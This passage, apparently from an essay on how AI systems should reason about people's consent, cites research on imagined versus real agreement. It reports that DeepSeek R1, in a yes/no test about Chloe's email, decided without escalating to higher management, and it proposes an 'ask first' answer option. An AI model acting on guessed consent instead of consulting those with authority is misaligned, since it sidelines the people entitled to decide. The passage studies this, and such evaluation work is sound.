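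In many such cases, a system could avoid guessing. Levine and colleagues propose using both real and imagined negotiation, and they ask when an AI system should consult the people involved. In one of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbor has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. A system that knew this wouldn't have to imagine anyone's consent before advising the police to let the party continue. AI could make real agreements easier to reach by contacting people and keeping track of what they have allowed, so agreements would need to be imagined less often.

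When nobody can reach the owner, the assistant could ask someone with the authority to decide, as Radkani and Saxe's theory suggests. DeepSeek R1 considered going to higher management about Chloe's email but rejected the idea because it would add delay and uncertainty. The test allowed only yes or no answers, so models got no credit for asking. Adding "ask first" as a third answer, and including owners who would say no, would show whether a model can tell a case like the unconscious patient's from one like Chloe's.
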